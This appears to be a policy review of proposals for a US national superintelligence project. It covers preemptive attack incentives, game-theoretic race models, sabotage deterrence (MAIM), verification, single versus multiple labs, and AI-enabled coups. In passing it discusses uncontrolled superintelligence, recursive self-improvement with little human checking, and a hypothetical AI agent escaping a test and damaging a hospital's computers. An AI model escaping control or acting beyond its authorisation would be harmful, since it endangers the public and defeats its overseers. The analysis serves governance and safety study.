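Nuclear powers hesitate to attack one another because each could strike back after being hit. If superintelligence would let the United States disable China's nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to their country's survival. They would have to act before it was finished, because afterwards they could no longer deter an attack. They might launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and bet that Washington wouldn't respond with a full nuclear strike. The paper argues that a rational government might prefer this gamble to permanent subordination.

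The United States could avoid provoking an attack if its nuclear-armed rivals hadn't realised how important superintelligence is. Katzke and Futerman reply that such rivals wouldn't be racing, so the United States wouldn't need to race either. That doesn't follow, because a government might start early, hoping to finish before its rivals realised this. But the plan would work only while the rivals failed to notice a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

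Secrecy might also prevent an attack, if China knew about the project but not how close it was to success. The paper argues that this is unlikely to work, because China could monitor electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements. Finally, China might hold back if it thought it had a good chance of winning. The race would then be very close, with both sides putting almost everything into speed, and the United States would not have the safety margin that a lead is supposed to provide.

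Better security doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal the project's research and model weights, it can keep pace cheaply and the United States loses the lead it paid for. But security that prevents theft gives China a stronger reason to attack, so the isolated sites that the Harris brothers propose could make war more likely if they work as intended. Imperfect security might leave China confident enough to wait, but only because it could stay close behind.

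All this gives China a motive to attack, but doesn't show that it would. An attacker would still risk nuclear war, and the paper admits that Chinese policy is hard to predict. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays that disagree about what makes a race dangerous. In one, Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, so the fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if superintelligence didn't make such a strike possible.

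Sarah Kreps fears a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer because it would end that uncertainty sooner. A secret national project would make the race faster but not more transparent.

### What the winner would face

A state that built superintelligence first without being attacked would still have to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that the racers' own assumption, that a superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, makes it both worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that powerful could, if nobody controlled it, also defeat the armed forces of the country that built it. It would be more likely because much of a superintelligence's military value would come from acting on its own, unlike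 nuclear weapons, which someone has to launch.

The argument that a race makes loss of control more likely is less direct. To give a decisive advantage, a superintelligence would have to be far ahead of all other advanced AI systems and existing armies. According to the paper, this would require extremely rapid progress, perhaps because AI systems had taken over AI research. Methods for controlling one generation of systems might then fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to replace them. Competition would also draw money and staff away from safety.

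One objection is that a leading country might pull ahead slowly and keep control throughout. The paper's reply, in a footnote, is that slow gains would spread to other countries, and that rivals would see the result coming in time to intervene. This is plausible, though a country that hoarded its chips and kept its methods secret might keep slow gains for longer than the paper expects.

The third danger the paper describes is that a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power at home, making a coup much easier. Supporters of a race say they want to protect liberal democracy from China, but a race would require building the system quickly, in secret and without public input. The paper argues that American democracy would probably not survive winning such a race.

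### The trust dilemma

A supporter of racing might accept all three dangers and still say that the United States has no choice, because if it doesn't build superintelligence, China will. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects this argument, which it notes has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

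Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race turn the situation into a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

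The printed table lists the column player's payoff first, the reverse of the usual order. If the payoffs were read in the usual order, a state would get 2 for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone, so restraint would always be the better choice and there would be no dilemma. The paper's definition of the game rules out that reading.

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. With these payoffs, restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

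These payoffs are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, restraint would be the better choice only if the United States thought China more likely than not to hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever China did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The table also rates restraint alone only one point below mutual racing. If American leaders instead rated domination by China at minus 10, restraint would be better only if *p* was above 11/19, or about 58%.

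So the dispute is mainly about what a state would gain by racing alone. Someone who expects a lone racer to build a controllable superintelligence without being attacked will put the payoff well above 10. The paper puts it at 2 because it argues that a lone racer would probably face at least one of the three dangers it describes.

The paper also gives an example of a rational government that races. In it, American leaders believe that if they build a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it. If they wait, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider as disastrous as losing control of their own, whether or not China can control it. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because building halves the risk.

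If a Chinese system also carried a 10% risk of loss of control, waiting would be safer for humanity as a whole, with a risk of 2% (10% of 20%) compared with 10% from building. The authors cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, but they don't expect governments to think like him. Even for a selfish government, waiting would be safer if an agreement cut the chance of China building to below 10%. It would also be safer if the chance of the American project starting a disastrous war, which the example leaves out, added more than ten percentage points to the risk of building.

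### What other models find

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by economists at RAND, reaches a gloomier result with different rules. In its model, exactly one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each decides only whether to go faster by spending less on reducing risk. Both are likely to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Neither country can choose a world without AGI, the outcome Katzke and Futerman want both to prefer.

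Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because rivals could steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centres or stay close enough behind to prevent a decisive advantage. Racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. They therefore look to agreements and deterrence to make restraint the better choice. They decline to say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will.

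*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a more detailed model. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence for now. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from catastrophe is measured against the value of winning safely, so a harm of 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.

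In their formulas, whether states race depends heavily on that cost. Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the cost of catastrophe is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure it can win has less reason to take risks.

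Unequal states can end up in a different position, labelled "subversion" in the paper, in which the leader pauses and the other state races. This happens if the leader would win nine times out of ten on equal terms and the harm from catastrophe is set between about 1 and 3.7. The leader has room to be careful, while the other state has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. This might disturb American officials who believe they are ahead, because the weaker state prefers to race even when it knows the leader has stopped, so a lack of mutual trust isn't the problem.

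In some models, such as the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared disaster would be, because fear of coming second leaves them little reason to wait. A state that holds back alone would still suffer from a disaster its rival caused, so a worse disaster doesn't necessarily make holding back alone more attractive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who suffers, who can stop and how bad it is to come second, and game theory can't settle those questions.

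### Do leaders want what their countries want?

All these models treat a country as one player, but individuals make the decisions. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and point to America's four-year presidential terms. A president might gain votes from an early success and be out of office before the worst risks appeared. Companies and armed forces also have their own reasons to favour a race.

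This objection is strongest against the third danger, the concentration of power at home. That would be terrible for most citizens, but the people holding the power might welcome it. The Chinese leadership has no liberal democracy to lose. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states care above all about survival, and a state can survive the end of its democracy. War and loss of control, however, would threaten leaders along with everyone else, so the case for a trust dilemma is stronger if it rests on those two dangers alone.

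### Could each side check on the other?

A public promise to hold back would be too weak, because no penalty for breaking it would match the stakes. Katzke and Futerman rely instead on verification, meaning ways for each state to check that the other is keeping an agreement. Under the payoffs they assume, each state needs only modest confidence that the other is complying, and it needs less as mutual restraint becomes more valuable.

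Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this problem is smallest when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and the technology isn't widely used in the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. But they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and no economy would depend on it yet. States could protect other secrets by keeping these sites separate from the computers that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks.

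Vaynman and Volpe themselves are less hopeful about AI. Their essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues places it in an arms-control "dead zone", where inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. They are writing about AI in general, so they don't directly contradict the claim about superintelligence. But American companies now plan commercial data centres of several gigawatts, so observers can no longer tell what a site is for from its size. A superintelligence project might look like ordinary commercial development until quite late, and companies could sell its intermediate products.

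A government might also hide a smaller site inside a steelworks or another factory that already uses a lot of power. This would be difficult with today's largest training runs. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed.

*The Manhattan Trap* predicts little need for enforcement, because fear of a renewed race might be enough to make both sides comply. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties would have to be very strong, and they admit that few concrete proposals exist. A shorter version of the Manhattan Trap argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), suggests starting with talks between American and Chinese officials and technical experts, followed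 perhaps by an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner hoped that a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down near the end of the race and make its system safe. Supporters of racing also argue that slowing AI development would slow safety research, because safety researchers need to study the most advanced models and could use them as assistants.

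Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much of this research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour. A warning from such a test is useful only if the developer can stop, and a race makes stopping harder. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Laws, treaties and public debate can't speed up to match.

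A much older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows how far a lead can help. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins, so caution slows a team down. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

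When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. With half as much enmity, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.5. A lead increases safety, but bitter rivals need a much larger one to be equally safe. A national project that increased hostility with China could therefore cancel out the safety its lead was supposed to provide.

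The most surprising result is about information. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when capability can vary over a range twice as wide as safety.

| | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

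Teams that know nothing about their position are the most careful. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and two teams that know they are nearly level both cut corners to get in front. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it reduces the risk in some conditions where each team knows only its own capability. It can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own when enmity is low and taking risks matters more than skill.

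The information result depends heavily on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes that rule and finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small advantage makes victory very likely. In less decisive races, rivals often benefit from learning that they are far apart, because they then compete less.

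An inspector can confirm that a rival has stopped pursuing superintelligence without revealing how close it came, so a well-designed agreement could build trust without exposing every detail. But if the agreement collapsed, each side would probably know more about the other's chips and data centres than before. Two states that had learned they were evenly matched might then race harder than if they had never inspected each other.

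## The warning that rivals would sabotage a national project

Katzke and Futerman warned that a race to superintelligence could provoke an attack. Three months later, in March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed using the threat of attack to prevent such a race. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a runaway system, rather than sabotage the project.

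### Why a rival would attack

That September, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Like Katzke and Futerman, they argue that rivals would see one state's sole access to superintelligence as a threat to their survival. An American promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the United States lost control of the system, the result could be just as dangerous to Russia, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country. American allies would also have reason to worry.

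The essay predicts that the decisive lead will come from "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. This could turn a lead of a few months into a huge one.

A rival would also have plenty of targets. Frontier data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

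The warning applies equally to private projects, because a rival would have as much to fear from an American company that built superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja say most frontier companies are planning for recursion. A declared national project might still look more threatening. But a government that ran the only project could order it to stop, which would make a deal with Beijing easier to keep.

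### How the deterrent would work

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead act first to stop a project it considered an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to strike back with, so the comparison gives little idea of how the United States or China would react to sabotage.

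The sabotage would increase in a series of steps that the paper calls an escalation ladder. A state would start with espionage, then secretly interfere with training runs, then launch open cyberattacks. If those failed, it could physically attack data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down before the next.

They think the world is already approaching this situation, and they want governments to make it more stable. Rivals would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, agree on the steps of the escalation ladder and let one another inspect data centres. They would build those data centres far from cities, as the Harris brothers also proposed, but would not protect them so heavily that rivals became alarmed. The authors also want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists,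 and the United States to make more of its own AI chips. They therefore expect competition with China to continue, but without a bid for sole control of superintelligence.

It is hard to tell how much of MAIM is prediction and how much is advice, as Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The difference matters to an American official because a national project must prepare for sabotage if it is coming anyway, whereas the United States could reject MAIM if it is only a policy.

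### Can rivals see what the other is building?

Deterrence by sabotage requires each state to recognise a dangerous project in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would mostly count chips and data centres, which reveal little about better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, although American agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years. Rivals of the United States would also have to watch at least a dozen labs that develop frontier models, often at several sites.

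States could miss a real breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for superintelligence were rare. If, for illustration, 5 in every 100 large AI projects were real bids and spies judged any project correctly 90% of the time, they would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of the flagged projects would be harmless.

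Arnold adds that a state that expects its rival to make such a mistake has a reason to strike first. Spying could make matters worse, because agents who monitor a project can also steal from it. A government might also spread false information to make its project look weaker than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM at least offers ways to reduce them. They are right that states would spy on and fear one another without MAIM. But they also agree that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken attacks, so the stability they promise depends on inspections that don't exist yet.

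Getting those inspections would be difficult too. The paper says the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand transparency. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see. It could threaten something unrelated to the suspected project, but that would be closer to blackmail than deterrence. Talks might avoid the problem if both governments wanted inspections for their own reasons.

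### Where the line would be, and how long rivals would have

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that a rival would be justified in disrupting a project once it reaches intelligence recursion, where a huge number of AI systems design the next generation by themselves. This red line is much clearer than "AGI", which they agree is too vague to deter anyone.

However, AI research is becoming automated gradually. Abecassis describes this as a "salami slicing" problem, as do Wildeford and Delaney: a state makes progress in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built to write ordinary software also becomes better at AI research, so there may be no separate, suspicious programme for spies to find. Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after training.

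Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that use words such as "reasonable". This is a good defence of some vagueness, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because, unlike a grid failure, the moment when a lab's researchers stop checking the AI systems' work might go unnoticed outside the lab.

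Timing is also disputed. Abecassis thinks recursion could go too fast for rivals to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. If it were faster, they would have states use inspections to enforce an earlier line. Abecassis prefers to start with an earlier line, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A foreign government could monitor these more easily, but the line would also cover a great deal of commercial AI, and today's largest private data centres might already cross it.

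### Would sabotage stop a project?

A threat can deter a state by making success unlikely or by adding further punishment. MAIM begins with the first method, since the saboteur attacks the project itself. Abecassis doubts this would work. A developer that noticed interference with a training run could go back to an earlier saved version. Physical damage would also be limited. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An attacker trying to disable chips at many sites, run by different organisations, would struggle to disable a much larger share.

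If sabotage only causes delay, a government that hopes to dominate the world may accept the delay. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its programme, and a successful attack would do no worse, so the state may as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still be useful. A determined state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose less dangerous methods if it knew that rivals were most likely to attack a project attempting recursion. If it ignored repeated warnings, everyone would know its intentions. MAIM would then slow a race but not necessarily prevent it, which is a weaker but more believable claim.

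Wildeford and Delaney also think the threat of sabotage may be hard to believe. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American data centre would have to take that into account, and a missile strike would be even riskier.

Rivals would have less reason to sabotage an American project if they doubted that sabotage would work. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that they consider American domination as bad as nuclear war and see a 20% chance that the project will lead to domination. If sabotage were certain to stop the project, they would gain by attacking as long as the risk of starting a nuclear war was below 20%. If sabotage had only an even chance of working, that risk would have to be below 10%. Washington could discourage an attack either by protecting its data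 centres or by making retaliation more likely.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States would promise massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide how far its research had got. They call this risky, but think it isn't obviously riskier than a world in which states sabotage one another without agreed limits, and that it would keep an American victory possible. The Harris brothers recommend something similar for a national project.

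States might also fail to sabotage a dangerous project because they don't see the danger. AI training is a normal commercial activity, and firing missiles at data centres would shock the world. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand the technology, and say Chinese analysts are probably as alert to its importance as American ones. Rehman and colleagues object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", to which Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance is more so. Both claims can be true, but leaders whose data centres had been attacked would probably not accept that the attack was self-defence.

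### Security and dispersed computing

Better security usually benefits an AI lab, but it would weaken Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Barnett and Scher say security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. No one has shown how to leave a site open to Chinese intelligence while reliably keeping everyone else out.

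A national project that reached RAND's level 5 would be secure against both. Katzke and Futerman warn that such security could provoke an attack, possibly before the site opened, because a rival that saw it under construction might strike while it still could. Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals could take heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as proof of hostile intentions.

Dispersed computing would also weaken the deterrent. If developers learned to train frontier models across many smaller or hidden sites, an attacker would have to find and disable far more of them. A commenter defending the paper below Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power concentrated and lightly protected. That would be an unusual promise for a government to make about its most valuable technology, though the United States and the Soviet Union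 agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

Researchers at RAND draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. If a country could survive an attack on its data centres, a rival would gain less by attacking them, and the country would be under less pressure to strike first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

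The choice between these approaches depends on how decisive an advantage superintelligence would give. If a state could survive coming second, resilience makes attacks less tempting and has little downside. But if the first state to finish would dominate all the others, resilience would deprive a rival of the one means that might have stopped it, and the rival would have more reason to escalate beyond the data centres.

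Barnett and Scher rate the Threat of Sabotage scenario "high" for war, "mid" for loss of control and lock-in, and "low" for misuse. Its ratings for loss of control and lock-in are better than a national project's, but its rating for war is no better. The scenario's main advantage is slower AI development. They call its stability ambiguous and see it mainly as a possible step towards an agreement that both sides could verify.

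### What happens in war games

No state has openly threatened to sabotage another's superintelligence project, so researchers have used games to explore what might happen. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each team tries to develop "radically transformative AI" while dealing with the others. The study covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

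Players in the games spied constantly, and the theft of model weights or algorithms was one of the most common events. Companies usually sided with their own governments. Races often ended with the losing bloc taking military action to stop the winner from using its system, which is roughly what *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts. The facilitators said running the games had made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

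Other results fit the paper less well. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so nobody gained the monopoly that would justify an attack. Disrupting the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it. This supports Abecassis, who says covert sabotage was common in the two tabletop exercises he describes. He adds that he had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development, which continued more slowly on both sides.

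The games also give some support to government control. Players usually managed to cooperate only when governments took over companies or formed partnerships with them. Takeovers were easier for China and partnerships for the United States. Even then, players often deceived one another about whether they were keeping their agreements. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states, and they grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement.

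This evidence is suggestive at best. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report what "often" or "typically" happened in the facilitators' experience, but not how many of the 43 games ended in war. The game puts players in a race from the start, so it can't show that real governments would choose to race. Its designers also decided how quickly AI would advance and what an attack could achieve. The last game took place eight months before the MAIM paper appeared, so players had no agreed deterrent and the study can't show whether one would have restrained them.

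### Chinese statements and the new dialogue

Chinese officials have not publicly threatened sabotage in response to American plans, and when they talk about AI and the United States, they mostly call for cooperation. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, as saying in September 2026 that Beijing wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. China has been more confrontational about chips. In November its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against new American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

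This is weak evidence about how China would react to a national project. No such project exists, and a government planning covert sabotage would be unlikely to announce it. But deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, and Beijing hasn't publicly explained any red line it may have for American superintelligence.

The two governments did begin to build one thing MAIM needs, a way to talk during a crisis. President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes a disagreement about what to call the subject. Trump said Xi seemed to like his term "super intelligence", while the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The Trump administration uses the phrase for AI in general, so the "Super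 Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about the kind of system that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected modest results from the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said cooperation was harder because China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up.

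In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military action autonomously. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi asked for more coordination on safety. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

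The two sides had planned a formal round of the dialogue for November, but public reports don't make clear whether it took place. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

An incident channel could help prevent a disaster if an American AI agent escaped during a test and damaged a Chinese hospital's computers, because the United States could quickly explain that it wasn't an attack. The channel would do much less to reassure China about a national project. Chinese officials would want to know what the United States was training and how close it was to recursive self-improvement, and neither government had publicly agreed to let the other check.

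## One national project or several companies

A national project would alarm rivals abroad, and it would also change who holds power at home. If the American government merged the leading labs, a single organisation would decide how fast to go, how carefully to test and who could use the results. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares that arrangement with several competing projects. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published it as a rough note two weeks after the US-China Commission asked for a new Manhattan Project. Much of the comparison applies to any merger of the labs, including a private one.

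### The case for a single project

A company that wants to slow down has to worry that its competitors won't. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, thinks a key advantage of a government project is that it could set one list of dangerous capabilities at which work must stop, and no domestic rival could get ahead by using a laxer list.

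A monopoly could also use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a later note on a project shared between governments, says that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. It predicts that far more safety work will be done once AI systems can do the research, so extra time would be most valuable just after that point. The project could also hold back the most dangerous uses of AI while it developed others.

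A single project would have fewer copies of the model weights to guard, and the government could halt development by stopping that one project. If one of five labs halts a training run, the other four can carry on. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of centralised power, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

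Having fewer projects may also reduce the chance of a fatal mistake. Suppose that any project that builds superintelligence has a 5% chance of losing control of it, and that projects fail independently. With five projects, the chance that at least one loses control is about 23%. The real difference between one project and five would probably be smaller, because labs use similar methods and would tend to share the same faults. A single project that rushed to beat China might also run a risk well above 5%.

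### Why the effects on racing and security are unclear

Forethought agrees that a merger would reduce racing between Western labs, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because labs look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. They may build safer products too, if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. Customers will find that hard to judge, since someone who uses a model to write software learns little about how it would behave if it ran a power grid.

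If several companies develop advanced AI instead of a single project, regulating the worst effects of competition between Western labs is "pretty feasible", according to the note. Two years later, the leading American labs were still regulating themselves under a voluntary accord, so the case for several companies is weaker than it looked in 2024.

How a merged project would affect the race with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A country that is further ahead has less reason to hurry, so speeding up American development could allow the United States to go more slowly later. Pooling the labs' chips would help, and Epoch AI estimates that it might gain about a year. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and produce fewer competing ideas. China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of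 chips.

Political pressure could also keep a national project from using a larger lead to pause. If officials had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to tell the public that it was stopping while it was ahead.

The effect on security is just as hard to predict. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to spend and closer help from the government. But it would be a more valuable target, and spies might attack before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a project much larger than all the existing labs together could be harder to protect than they are. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without combining them.

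Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves. China has the skill to overcome better defences and would have the strongest motive, while most criminals and terrorists would fail. Merging the companies' efforts is therefore more likely to keep a dangerous model from terrorists than from China. That is a real benefit, but Aschenbrenner and the Commission wanted a single project mainly because of China.

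### Why Forethought leans against a merger

The note argues more confidently that a single project would concentrate power. Such a project would have more resources than any one of several, and no equally skilled competitor could expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the White House, since a president can give far more attention to one project than to each of five.

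Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could have the right to adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and rules could stop the project from lobbying politicians or buying media companies. But while companies lose customers if they stop selling good products, only a rule would make a monopoly keep sharing its models, and the politicians who control it could change that rule. Forethought had seen no plan that explained what would make a project obey its checks once it had enormous power.

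The paper tentatively concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", because it would fairly clearly concentrate power, while its benefits are unclear. The paper also lists ways this could be wrong. The government might be unable to secure several companies, or regulation might fail to restrain them. China might also lack the chips to respond, which would leave the United States with a longer lead.

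They also put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who considers loss of control much more likely will care more about preventing it and less about who governs the project. But that person should favour a merger only if it would make loss of control less likely, which depends on how it would affect racing, and that is uncertain.

The note argues that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It suggests two compromises. Under the first, companies would stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Under the second, a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The second would end the domestic race to train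 larger models, and companies would still compete to sell AI, but someone would have to stop the central project from using its best model for its own purposes.

### How a few people could take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group, or even one person, could use control of advanced AI to take over a democracy. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They make no claim about how many leaders would attempt this.

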